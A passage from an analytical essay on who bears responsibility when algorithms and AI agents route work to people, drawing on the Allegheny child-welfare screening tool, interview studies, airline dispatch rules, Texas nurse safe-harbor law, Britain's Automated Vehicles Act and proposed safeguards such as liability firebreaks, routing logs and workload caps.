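A software fault let researchers see how screeners treated wrong scores. For more than a year, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, often recording a zero where a family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores they should have seen. They used calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

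Screeners sent 66% of the cases labelled "mandatory" for investigation, and they and their supervisors closed the rest. When the label was a mistake, they sent 57%. The screeners didn't know about the error, but they could read the family's records and had heard the call.

They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The results of the investigations largely supported their decisions. Social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose correct score was higher, compared with 15% of the other families investigated.

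The screeners did take the tool into account. Before the county introduced it, they called for an investigation in 58% of the cases that it would have correctly labelled "mandatory", and afterwards they did so in 71%.

The results may overstate how well the screeners did, because De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores later, when some of the records had changed. For example, a record might name a different suspected abuser. If an investigation turned up information that raised the recalculated score, the screener would seem to have noticed a risk that the tool had missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered much less than the fault.

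The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started afterwards would do as well. If not, the county would be relying on a check that weakens as experienced staff leave, and a new screener who missed a wrong score would have a better excuse than an experienced one.

### Blame for overruling the score

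Like a judge with a risk score, a screener may feel safest following the tool. The approval rule adds to that pressure, because she can open an investigation on her own but needs her supervisor's approval to close a high-scoring case. If the child is later hurt, the file will show that both of them overruled the tool.

Screeners and supervisors still closed a third of the flagged cases, so fear of blame can't have dominated their decisions. But it may have influenced them, and some closures may not have been judgments about risk. About 45% of calls led to an investigation both before and after the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that the agency investigates as many cases as it can staff. A screener might close a borderline case because there are too few investigators, and whoever sets the budget would share responsibility for that.

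*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises an interview study by Kawakami and colleagues, in which screeners had received minimal information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. They made a shared game of trying to find out more about it. A screener in that position would struggle to justify overruling a score, because she could explain her own view of the family but not where the tool had gone wrong.

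Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues also found that decisions based on the score alone would have been racially biased, and that screeners reduced the bias by overriding some of the tool's recommendations. A 2022 Pulitzer Center report cites another study, co-authored by a researcher who had audited the tool. That study estimated that if the tool had acted alone and selected a similar share of calls, it would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children, compared with about half of all other children. GroupLens (2022), a research group whose members worked on the Cheng study, describes a screener who looked at a family's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. In her view, a prison term from ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today".

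Katherine Rittenhouse and her co-authors reach a more favourable conclusion in a paper accepted in May 2026, finding that the tool's introduction reduced the disparity between Black and White children in both screening decisions and removals from home. One co-author led the tool's development, so independent confirmation would be useful. The results don't necessarily conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared the screeners' decisions with what the tool would have done alone. Rittenhouse and her co-authors looked at what changed when screeners got the tool. Screeners who use the tool and sometimes overrule it could be fairer than screeners without it or the tool alone.

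If so, it would be a mistake to judge screeners by how often they agree with the score. A manager who did that would count some of their most useful decisions as errors, and could later blame a screener for following a score she had learned not to question.

Allegheny County still uses the tool. Its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, as of 2026, describes it as support for screeners and supervisors, who combine the score with their own expertise and can open an investigation, offer services or choose a less intrusive response. The page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, which is broader than the foster care prediction in the 2019 document. The difference matters for blame because foster care is partly a decision by officials, and a child can suffer harm that no agency discovers. A screener who closed a low-scoring case would look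 more careless if people thought the tool had predicted the child's safety.

The county is unusually open about who worked on its tool. It names the university researchers who built it, the two outside evaluators and the two ethicists who reviewed it. It also let De-Arteaga and colleagues publish their study of a fault in its software.

### Workers who explain a machine's decision

Court files and decision logs rarely record what it is like to answer for a system that someone else controls. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used. Six were doctors, five worked in banking and lending, and the researchers grouped the other five under "management", including two crew members at a chain. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half and took place at work, where the participants also demonstrated their systems.

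The study found three arrangements. The doctors got suggestions from the AI but made the final decisions. In the management group, the AI assigned shifts and tasks or made recommendations that people were expected to follow. In finance, the AI approved or refused loans, and the five employees had to tell the customers. They were the only workers in the study who had to explain decisions made entirely by the AI.

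One banker said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer had two customers, friends in very similar situations, and the system approved one and refused the other. He could only apologise and say he didn't know why. Two branch managers had seen customers refused after bankruptcies caused by medical costs or a natural disaster. They thought the system had left out important context, but they had little opportunity to add it or change the result.

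Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that a worker remains accountable for an outcome after the authority to decide it has moved to the AI. They use "accountability" broadly, to include both explaining a decision and suffering its consequences. An angry customer usually can't discipline a banker. The interviews are therefore good evidence that these employees had to explain decisions they did not control, but weaker evidence that anyone blamed them.

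The workers who received shifts and tasks from software were in a position more like that of people who handle routed cases. At one chain, someone visited every week to check that the crew was following the system. A crew member wanted to know why the same colleague was always at the bar, and guessed that the software favoured faster workers. Explaining one shift would not have settled this, because his complaint was about the pattern. Similarly, a reviewer who suspects she gets more than her share of hard cases would need to see her colleagues' cases as well as her own.

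A recruiting director whose system only made recommendations still said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The Allegheny screeners faced a similar expectation, which was written into their approval rule. But a supply chain analyst said that when people ignored the assignments, it disrupted everyone else's work. His concern is reasonable, since a case that one handler declines usually goes to a colleague.

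The study covered 16 people, too few to show how common these arrangements are. Each arrangement also occurred mainly in one industry, so the bankers' frustration might come from lending as much as from the AI. Lee and colleagues interviewed only workers, so the people who bought the systems had no chance to explain their choices.

SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a larger project with similar findings, reported in Harvard Business Review by Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, who spent several years studying banking, recruitment and biotechnology. They found that employers expected workers to justify and defend AI decisions that the workers hadn't made. When the workers could no longer learn from the people they explained the decisions to, the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer. A worker under that pressure may eventually stop looking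 for errors, and would then be partly at fault for the ones she missed.

### Records of control and records of blame

Outsiders learned in different ways who controlled the three systems. Former employees described EviCore's dial to journalists. Dutch regulators and members of parliament extracted the facts years after the damage, while Allegheny County published much of the information itself. For all three, it is now fairly clear who could change the rule and what the handler could do about a case once it arrived.

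It is much less clear whom people blamed. The Allegheny logs record each screener's decision but not what her supervisor told her after a child was hurt. ProPublica does not report whether EviCore ever disciplined a doctor over a wrongful denial. In the Netherlands, ministers faced the most visible consequences, which doesn't fit the crumple zone pattern, but parents may well have blamed the official whose name was on the letter. Employers usually keep disciplinary decisions private, so the lack of known cases is poor evidence that handlers escaped blame.

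Researchers could match complaints and disciplinary decisions to a router's logs to check whether handlers who got harder cases, or more cases, also got more of the blame. They could also check whether the people who judged those handlers had seen the workload figures. The employer will often hold both sets of records but may be reluctant to let anyone compare them.

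## Existing rules that divide responsibility between assigner and handler

A law can settle in advance who is responsible for an assignment and who is responsible for the work that follows. American airlines have had such a rule since 1964, and nurses in Texas have a legal way to object to unsafe assignments. Britain has passed a law on self-driving cars, though its main provisions are not yet in force. Lawmakers didn't write any of these rules for AI systems that assign cases, but each one covers people who have to take on work that a person or machine hands them.

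### Airline dispatch

Before an American airliner leaves, the pilot in command and a dispatcher on the ground must agree that it should. The dispatcher helps plan the flight and follows its progress. The eCFR's *Flight Operations* (1964), part of the federal aviation rules, makes the two jointly responsible for preflight planning, delay and release, and the airline responsible for operational control as a whole.

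Their other duties are separate. The dispatcher must monitor the flight, pass on safety information, and cancel or replan the flight if either the dispatcher or the pilot thinks it can't operate safely. Once the plane is under way, the pilot is in command and responsible for the safety of everyone on board.

The joint duty has practical effect because either the pilot or the dispatcher can stop the flight. The eCFR's *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules* (1964) require a dispatcher to specifically authorise each flight before it starts, except after short stops on the way. Under the eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release* (1996), the pilot and the dispatcher may sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely.

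In the air, the pilot may not continue towards an airport if either she or the dispatcher thinks the flight can't get there safely, unless she believes that no other option is safer. Continuing in that case counts as an emergency, and she must report any departure from the rules in writing. The Federal Aviation Administration confirmed in a legal interpretation that the dispatcher can't declare an emergency against the pilot's decision and may declare one only when he can't reach her (FAA, 2010).

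The dispatcher must also know enough to share the decision. The eCFR's *Aircraft Dispatchers* (1999) requires dispatchers to hold a licence. Applicants must be at least 23 and pass a practical test and a written test that includes weather and human factors. They also need either a course of at least 200 hours or two years of related experience. Under the eCFR's *Aircraft dispatcher qualifications*, dispatchers must spend about five hours a year watching crews at work, on the flight deck or in a simulator. No comparable rule requires the manager of a message queue to spend time watching a pharmacist work.

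The rules also cover the dispatcher's workload. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aircraft dispatcher* (1996) requires an airline to provide enough dispatchers to control each flight properly. *Aircraft dispatcher duty time limitations*, from the same code, requires a shift to start early enough for the dispatcher to study the weather before releasing any plane.

Suppose a dispatcher receives a report of severe turbulence shortly before departure and forgets to pass it on. The pilot signs the flight release and flies into the turbulence, and a passenger breaks an arm. The dispatcher is accountable for the missing report because he was required to give the pilot all available information about dangerous weather. The pilot is still responsible for her passengers, but she has a good excuse for signing. If the dispatcher had sent the report and both had signed anyway, both would be accountable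 for the release. If the airline had given him too many flights to check the weather for each, it would have failed in its own duty.

Two people who share a duty may each take less care because they count on the other. The pilot might sign because the dispatcher already has, while the dispatcher assumes the pilot will notice anything he missed. The rules limit this risk by giving each of them work that the other can't do, and by making each signature a statement of that person's own belief. This approach is reasonable, but it doesn't show that pilots read what they sign. An airline could check how often pilots ask for changes before signing. If they almost never do, even in bad weather, the signature is probably a formality.

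Commercial pressure can weaken the power to stop a flight too. The FAA's guidance document *AC 120 101 CHG 1* mentions that the NTSB, the agency that investigated the Tempe crash, recommended that the FAA tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule.

Flight dispatch is only partly like routing. The joint duty covers whether and when a flight leaves, not which pilot flies it. It also applies to one flight at a time, and a pharmacist can't discuss each of eighty messages with a colleague before opening it.

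The dispatch rules are still useful for thinking about software because they keep a person answerable for the release. An airline can use a program to plan a route, but only a person can hold the dispatcher's licence. The dispatcher may let someone else sign a release but can't delegate the authority to dispatch. For charter and similar flights, the dispatcher's place is taken by a director of operations, who may delegate tasks but not responsibility for them. Under a similar rule, a clinic could let software sort its messages, but someone there would still be responsible for the sorting.

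### Safe harbor for nurses in Texas

A nurse with too many patients has a harder choice than a pilot, since the patients still need care if she refuses. Some American states have "safe harbor" laws that protect nurses who object to an assignment, and an overview in American Nurse calls the Texas law the most established. The Texas Occupations Code's *Request for Peer Review Committee Determination* (2025) lets a nurse ask a committee of her peers whether an assignment violates her duty to patients. The Texas Board of Nursing's *General Information About Safe Harbor* (2020) explains the procedure:

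1. The nurse tells her supervisor in writing that she is invoking safe harbor. She must do this before she takes on the work, or when the work changes so much that she believes a patient may be harmed.
2. If patients need her immediately, she can object aloud, and the supervisor must write it down.
3. Before she leaves at the end of the shift, she writes a detailed account.
4. The committee decides whether the assignment violated her duty.

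The committee has 14 days, after which the head nurse has 48 hours to respond, according to the Texas Nurses Association's *Safe Harbor Nursing Peer Review Activity Sheet* (2010).

The nurse can usually do the work while the review is pending. Her employer may not punish her for requesting the review, and the Board of Nursing, which licenses her, may not discipline her for doing the work in that time. But she may not do the work if it is criminal or unprofessional, or if she lacks the basic skills to do it safely.

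The law gives less protection to a nurse who objects and refuses the work than to one who objects and then does it. The employer still can't punish her for asking, but it might discipline her for refusing. It must consider the committee's finding first, but the finding isn't binding if a nurse administrator believes in good faith that the committee was wrong.

Suppose a supervisor gives a night-shift nurse eight patients, two of them unstable. The nurse objects in writing but takes all eight because the supervisor can't find anyone else. While she is helping one of the unstable patients, the other stops breathing and suffers brain damage. The Board can't discipline her for accepting eight patients. If she also gave someone the wrong drug because she misread a label, safe harbor would probably not cover that mistake, because it wasn't part of what she was asked to do. The statute also doesn't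 address lawsuits by patients.

The law is less clear about who is responsible for giving her eight patients. Licensing agencies can act against someone who violates the safe harbor section, for example by retaliating against the nurse, but the section sets no penalty for the unsafe assignment itself. Another provision requires some review of the nurse's working conditions, even if no one is held responsible for them. Under section 301.405 of the Texas Occupations Code, a committee that reviews a report about a nurse must consider whether any deficiency in her care came from something beyond her control. If it has reason to believe so, it must report this to the hospital's patient safety committee.

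Small employers are exempt, and Physicians Practice (2026) puts the cut-off at eight nurses. The nurse must also act in good faith, which the statute defines generously as having a reasonable factual or legal basis.

A supervisor who wants to avoid a record may refuse to sign the form. The Texas Board of Nursing says a refusal doesn't invalidate the request, but under the statute, the record of a spoken request is valid only if both the nurse and the supervisor sign it. A nurse who expects resistance is therefore safer writing the request herself.

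### Whether nurses use it

A right to object doesn't protect a nurse who is too afraid or too busy to use it. Objecting means challenging her supervisor at the start of a shift, often knowing that a colleague will get any patient she turns down. The New Mexico Legislature has published comments about staffing from the state's nurses. One nurse described a psychiatric ward with too few staff to watch patients who needed constant supervision, and wrote that "safe harbor was not invoked but I feel it should have been". Such comments show that nurses sometimes don't use the right, but not how often this happens.

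Texas's procedure makes the number of safe harbor requests hard to find. In *BON Safe Harbor Resources for Facilities*, the Texas Board of Nursing tells hospitals not to send it the form, which is for internal use, and the review records are confidential. Even a reliable count would be ambiguous, since a hospital with no requests might have safe assignments or nurses who are afraid to make a request. Comparing requests with patient numbers on each shift would help distinguish the two.

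Several provisions of the law are meant to make objecting easier. The first form is short, a nurse can object aloud in an emergency, no contract can take away the right to object, and hospitals must tell nurses that they have it. These provisions address some of the practical difficulties, but they can't remove a nurse's fear of being thought a bad colleague.

A right to object can also count against a person who doesn't use it. After an accident, a manager could say that the nurse should have objected if eight patients were too many. The nurse might also feel more responsible, as the drone operators with several options did.

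### When software assigns the patients

Some hospitals use patient-acuity software, which scores how much care each patient needs and can help decide how many patients each nurse gets. The Texas statute, last amended in 2019, doesn't mention software, but its wording probably covers these assignments. It applies when an employer asks a nurse to do something she believes violates her duty, and the request still comes from the hospital if it tells its nurses to follow the software's assignments.

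The paperwork is less suited to assignments made by software. When a nurse objects aloud, the supervisor must record who made the assignment. If software made it, the supervisor might enter her own name, although she only passed it on. She would then look responsible for a score she didn't set, and the record would omit the manager who chose how the software weighs each need.

A nurse can object without understanding the software by pointing to the patients in front of her. If a patient the software scored as stable gets worse during the shift, she can invoke safe harbor then, but she has to object before the harm happens. A nurse who trusts a score that is too low sees no reason to object, so the law protects her less when the software's mistake is harder to notice.

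Peer review also looks at one assignment at a time. If the software regularly underestimates the needs of confused patients, ten nurses might each make a request and get a separate answer. A patient safety committee could notice the pattern if someone compared the cases. The nurses would struggle to compare them themselves because the records are confidential.

More accurate scores wouldn't fix understaffing. Some of the New Mexico nurses described colleagues caring for up to eight seriously ill patients each, with no assistant. Software can move patients between nurses, but if a hospital has too few nurses, some will still have too many patients. The people who set the staffing budget should answer for that, whether a supervisor or a program assigns the patients.

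### Immunity in a self-driving car

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" while an approved self-driving feature is controlling the car and she is in a position to take over. During that time, she commits no offence that arises from the way the car drives, such as speeding. She must still be fit and qualified to drive, so the immunity doesn't cover being drunk or having no licence.

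Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to ensure that every approved car has an authorised self-driving entity. This is a company, which might be the manufacturer, with general responsibility for keeping the car up to the self-driving standard. The company must have the money and competence to do this, and a public register will record its name.

To meet that standard, a car must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road in case they need to intervene. Uber's test car in Tempe relied on its driver to watch the road, so she would not have had this immunity.

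The car may issue a "transition demand" for the user to take over, which starts a countdown. The government must set requirements so that, as far as practicable, users can notice the demand and have enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely during the countdown, signal when it ends, and respond safely if nobody takes over. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected at once, so the pilots had no such countdown.

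Suppose the countdown lasts ten seconds, a figure that the Act itself doesn't set.

| What happens | Is the user immune? |
|---|---|
| The car hits a cyclist after five seconds, while still driving itself | Yes |
| She takes over after eight seconds and hits another car because the software had steered too close to it | Yes, unless she drove worse than a careful and competent driver would have |
| She ignores the demand, and an offence occurs after ten seconds | No, unless it results from the car's failure to cope safely with getting no response |

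The second row matters most for handlers. Under that rule, a person who inherits a bad situation is judged only on what she did with it. If the same test applied to the pharmacist, a panel would ask what a careful pharmacist would have done with that label and workload.

The immunity also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or parking offences if the user leaves the car where it stopped. She loses the immunity if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't approved to.

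A user who claims immunity must prove that the car was driving itself and that no countdown had ended. If she claims that the car failed to cope after the countdown, she needs only enough evidence to raise the question, and prosecutors must then disprove her claim beyond reasonable doubt. The best evidence for either claim will probably be in the car's data. The Act allows rules that make companies collect and share information, and it mentions public authorities and private businesses as recipients, but not the user. Handlers have a similar problem when their employer holds the router's logs.

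### Who pays, and who faces punishment

The user's immunity covers only criminal offences, so an injured cyclist can still get compensation even if nobody is convicted. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains that a 2018 law confirmed the role of insurers in compensating victims of accidents that involve automated vehicles.

The Act gives him less if he also wants someone punished. The company doesn't become guilty of careless driving in the user's place. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the government can suspend or withdraw the car's approval, and Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation* lists fines and orders to comply or provide redress among the possible penalties.

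The harshest penalties concern information. Someone at a company who gives the government false safety information can go to prison for up to five years, or up to 14 if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Withholding required information is also an offence, and a senior manager who consents to either offence is guilty of it too.

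These offences could apply to a policy setter who knows an error rate and hides it. They also make companies less tempted to avoid collecting figures that might look bad in court, but only if the government requires companies to report those figures.

None of these provisions protects drivers yet. The government can't approve a car under the Act until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and Parliament must approve the first one. On 17 June 2026, Lightwood announced a consultation on a draft in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, and full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

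The draft principles don't cover handing control back to the user, which matters most for blame. The UK government's consultation document, *Automated Vehicles*, says other rules will address this. *Regulating the future* (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026) reports that the government had asked for views on transition demands in December 2025. Until the government settles how long the countdown to a handover must be, nobody can say how much protection the immunity will give. If the countdown is too short, the company could return the risk to the user moments before a crash.

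Related restrictions on marketing will start sooner, on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. They seem intended to stop companies from advertising driver assistance as self-driving, which could lead people to believe they no longer have to watch the road.

### Comparing the three laws

The laws differ in what moves the blame and in who has to act before the harm occurs.

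| | What moves the blame | What must happen first | Who answers for the assignment or the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline dispatch | A joint duty | Pilot and dispatcher both sign | The dispatcher, the pilot and the airline |
| Texas safe harbor | A protected objection | The nurse objects | Nobody in particular |
| *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* | Immunity | The government approves the car | A named company, mainly to a regulator |

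A joint duty would probably have helped the pharmacist most. If a manager had been required to sign a statement that her queue was safe, he would have had a reason to look at the figures first, and his name would have been in the file next to hers. She would still have had to answer for missing the last line of the message.

Safe harbor would have helped her only if she had noticed how tired she was, perhaps around the sixtieth message, and stopped to object. It would work better for a pharmacist whose quota is plainly too high from the start of the shift than for one whose attention fades slowly.

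European Union law relies on oversight and information more than on any of these methods. The EU AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU Platform Work Directive requires companies such as ride-hailing platforms to regularly evaluate how their automated decisions affect the people who work through them.

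Full immunity would be a poor fit for the pharmacist. The user of a self-driving car is immune because she isn't driving, but the pharmacist reads the message and decides what to do about it. If nobody could hold her responsible for that decision, she would have less reason to read the whole message. Immunity makes more sense for the bankers who only passed on the software's refusals.

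## Proposed safeguards for AI systems that assign work to people

Lawmakers wrote the rules on dispatch, nursing and self-driving cars for particular jobs. For AI systems that assign work more generally, most safeguards are still proposals. Some are meant for AI agents that pass jobs along a chain, and others would work just as well for a simple message queue.

Suppose the clinic replaces its refill label with AI agents. The manager tells one agent to clear the day's messages. That agent passes the refill requests to a second agent, run by a vendor, which sends the message about faintness to the pharmacist. In their work on delegation, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that a chain like this can create a moral crumple zone if it includes human experts "merely to absorb liability". Some of their safeguards would help the pharmacist, but others could make her position worse.

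### Liability firebreaks

The manager can't realistically check every agent below the first one, so Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks". These are points, set in advance by contract, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person who gave it the job for renewed authority. An agent that accepts liability is in effect insuring that person.

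The clinic could put a firebreak at the eightieth message of a pharmacist's shift. At that point, the vendor's agent would either accept liability for whatever followed or ask the manager whether it could keep sending the pharmacist messages. If the manager agreed, he couldn't say later that he hadn't known about her workload. Asking is better for handlers because the manager can change the quota.

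A lot depends on where the contract puts the firebreaks. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter ones for tasks that nobody can undo, such as a financial trade. Anyone can reassign a message by moving it to another queue, but that no longer undoes the assignment once the man has taken the pills. The contract must also say whom the agent asks for authorisation. If it asks whoever is logged in, the pharmacist will end up approving the assignments that overload her.

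### Who pays when an agent accepts liability

An AI agent has no money of its own, so its acceptance of liability is meaningless unless a person or company agrees to pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that whoever takes on a job should put a deposit in escrow and lose it if the work is bad. A dissatisfied customer would have a fixed period to challenge the work and would have to put up a matching deposit. If software couldn't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents would decide.

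A deposit covers losses only up to its own amount. If the vendor deposited $10,000 and the man's injuries cost $400,000, someone would still have to pay the other $390,000. Someone might also discover the error after the period for challenges has ended. The agent's reputation score would then fall, which gives the vendor a reason to be more careful but doesn't pay the man's hospital bill.

The scheme creates a bigger problem for handlers because it covers people who receive work as well as agents. Read literally, it would require the pharmacist to put down a deposit before she opened the message. Claims also pass down the chain. The manager claims from the company that runs the first agent. That company can't excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor, but it can claim from that subcontractor in turn. The pharmacist is last in the chain, so the vendor might pay the man and then try to recover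 the money from her. Tomašev and colleagues say contracts should protect those who receive work as rigorously as those who give it out. A ban on recovering money from handlers who made honest mistakes would fit that principle.

In practice, the company that uses the agent will probably have to pay. Collard (2026), in *AI acts like an employee*, describes a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible. Collard, an executive at the security company KnowBe4, warns that insurance may not cover a breach caused by an "autonomous error". SmarterArticles reports that a group at Harvard wants to classify AI agents as medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever controls the agent. Under that rule,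 the vendor and the clinic would share liability for a router because each has partial control of it.

A firebreak would be more convincing if the company behind the agent accepted liability in writing and had to show that it could pay, as the companies behind self-driving cars in Britain must.

### Provenance records and deliberate friction

Tomašev and colleagues also want a tamper-proof record of who delegated what to whom. After the man's collapse, it would show that his message went from the manager's agent to the vendor's agent and then to the pharmacist. It would name the manager and the vendor from the start, so the family wouldn't have to discover their involvement. But it wouldn't show why the vendor's agent chose the pharmacist or whether a doctor had been free.

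The other proposal is to slow people down when the system is uncertain or the situation is unusual, by requiring a written reason or an extra step. Routine work would still go through smoothly. The proposal uses a term from management theory, "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking about them. A message labelled as a refill request is probably well inside the pharmacist's zone.

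This would have helped the pharmacist only if the system had marked its wrong label as uncertain. Friction also takes time. If a quarter of her eighty messages each needed an extra minute, she would lose twenty minutes, and unless the manager lowered her quota she would have to read everything else faster. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that people who get too many prompts start approving them automatically. If the pharmacist did this, she could have a written justification on file for a message she had barely read.

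### A named owner for each system

A simpler proposal is to name one person who is responsible for each AI system. Without one, people disagree about whom to hold responsible. In a Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders, reported in Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter thought the employee using an AI agent should be responsible for a serious mistake, another quarter chose the employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. Only about 10% named the vendor. Naming the responsible person before an accident is better because nobody yet knows whose interests the choice will serve.

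An owner can also stop a system that is going wrong. *Entrepreneur* describes an American retailer whose AI emailed false refund and cancellation notices to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. Many organisations don't seem to have anyone in this role. According to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability*, a third of the 2,025 office workers in a 2025 survey by the software company Asana didn't know whom to contact about a problem with AI. An earlier Wharton report found that a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI. The rest may have only a chief AI officer, who can't monitor every queue.

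In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG asked 29 experts whether responsible governance would fail if it treated agents as autonomous decision makers. SmarterArticles reports that 72% agreed, or about 21 people. One of them, the company executive Amit Shah, said that calling agents autonomous helps companies launder blame. The article's four writers, not the panel, advised organisations to name an accountable human for every decision, although people sometimes cite the panel in support of this. The writers also advised organisations to govern the whole system, including its developers and the company that uses it.

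The panel's vote reflects the opinions of a small group of invited experts, so it can't show whether named owners prevent harm. Earlier in the same project, 69% of the experts in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* said that holding AI agents accountable requires new management approaches. The 25% who disagreed worried that treating AI as exceptional could distract from holding people and organisations accountable.

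SmarterArticles objects that naming someone is much easier than sharing responsibility, so organisations may name a nearby employee and do nothing more. Suppose the clinic names its senior pharmacist as the router's owner. She can't change the vendor's model, hire anyone, or lower a quota that the directors set. When the man collapses, the regulator and the newspapers have her name, so they blame her instead of her colleague.

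The owner's powers should be written down next to her name. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, which quotes mainly technology company executives, says that an owner must be able to change or suspend the system. Donna Wilczek, one of those executives, adds that whoever approves an agent's role is responsible for that design, while an employee who reviews one case is responsible only for the decision she can actually make. The senior pharmacist would need the power to stop the router and lower the quota, and the right to see what happened to patients afterwards. If she asked for another pharmacist and the directors refused, they should answer for the refusal.

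It would be easy to check whether an owner can really pause the router or change its settings. She may have had no reason to do either in three years, but she should at least be able to show that she has tested these controls.

### Matching accountability to control

Powerless owners are one example of people being held accountable for things they can't control. In *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 theory paper in the Academy of Management Review, Grote, Parker and Crowston argue that organisations reduce the risks of AI if they hold people accountable only for what those people control. Control lets people prevent harm, and accountability gives them a reason to do so. Grote and colleagues define control as being able to influence a situation, see what is happening, and predict what will happen next.

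Control and accountability can fall to different people. The pharmacist is accountable for the effects of a workload she doesn't control, while the manager controls the workload but may not be accountable to the patient. Grote and colleagues point out that these two situations are linked when the person in control passes accountability to someone without control, which describes well how a crumple zone forms.

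They make three main claims:

1. Developers and users are better able, and more willing, to avoid harm when their control and accountability match.
2. A match is more likely if an organisation considers early on how far the system will learn and act by itself, and how much control this leaves each person.
3. A match is more likely if the people involved decide on it together, instead of leaving it to one company's senior managers.

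Who should be held accountable depends on the system. If the system is simple and predictable, its users can answer for the results, as long as their employer gives them time to check its advice and doesn't punish them for overriding it. If users can't understand the system, accountability falls to the developers, who can freeze it at a tested version or restrict it to conditions like those in its training data. If senior managers push developers to build a system that even the developers can't control, those managers should answer for it.

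This works less well for routing, because a handler's lack of control often has little to do with how advanced the software is. The theory would seem to make the pharmacist accountable because the refill label is a simple system, even though a quota on paper could exhaust her as easily as a neural network could. Anyone who applies the theory to a router has to ask who controls the volume of work as well as who understands the model.

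The evidence is indirect. Grote and colleagues rely on earlier studies, including one by Hall and colleagues in which accountability caused less stress for people with more autonomy at work. They also cite a review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability reduces biased decisions only if people understand their biases. Both findings fit the theory, but neither shows that a clinic following it would miss fewer symptoms.

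People may also give up control to escape accountability. A manager, for example, might prefer a router that nobody understands. Grote and colleagues would move accountability up to the developers or senior managers so that it doesn't disappear. Their hope that everyone can negotiate a fair arrangement is less convincing. They argue that a vendor gains from making its system more transparent because it will face fewer liability claims. But a clinic's directors may gain from a high quota, and the pharmacist has little to bargain with.

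### A log of why each case went where

A routing log would supply the reasons that a provenance record leaves out. For the refill message, an entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Refill request, 94% confidence |
| Estimated accuracy | Doctor 99%, pharmacist 97% |
| Price of using one of their slots | Doctor 4 points, pharmacist 1 point |
| Final score | Doctor 95, pharmacist 96 |
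| Messages already sent to the pharmacist that shift | 80 |
| Policy in force | Quota of 100, set by the manager in March |

The numbers are invented, but Wu, Kher and Smyth proposed the calculation for staff with limited capacity. The router predicted that the doctor would do slightly better but assigned the message to the pharmacist to save the doctor's time, which may have been sensible. From the log, the manager can see that the pharmacist didn't make this choice and can tell the man, if he asks, why his own doctor never saw the message.

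With the log, the handler who has to defend herself and the manager who should have been watching can both see what the router calculated. But those calculations may be wrong. For example, the 97% might come from pharmacists at the start of their shifts. The clinic also holds the log and could use it to check how fast the handler reads. She would need a right to see her own entries, and some information about her colleagues' entries to find out whether she gets more than her share of hard cases. Tomašev and colleagues suggest protecting privacy in their own monitoring scheme by having a trusted outside service confirm facts without releasing the raw records.

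Such records proved useful in Allegheny County. Because the county had stored the scores its screeners saw, researchers could later work out how the screeners had responded to incorrect ones.

### Limits on workload

A cap on cases gives a handler back some of the control over her attention that she loses when a router can keep sending her work. Tomašev and colleagues discuss a similar limit, asking how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptable error rate. They note that the answer varies with the goal and the field. So no single cap will suit every clinic.

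Suppose a pharmacist handles 100 messages a shift and is tired for the last 20, with the same error rates as in the earlier example. Over 1,000 shifts, she reads 20,000 messages while tired, and about 40 of them mention a new symptom. She notices 32 and misses eight. With a cap of 80 messages a shift, a rested colleague who read the rest the next morning would notice 38 and miss two. Six more patients would have their symptoms noticed, but the 32 whose symptoms she would have noticed that evening would wait until morning. The cap is clearly better only if someone rested can read the extra messages the same day.

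A cap on experts' workload can also return cases to the AI. In the system that Saketos and colleagues designed, the model answers by itself when the queue for experts is full. This protects the expert from overload and blame, but no human checks the patient's case. Whoever sets the cap should therefore have to decide what happens to cases that arrive after it is reached.

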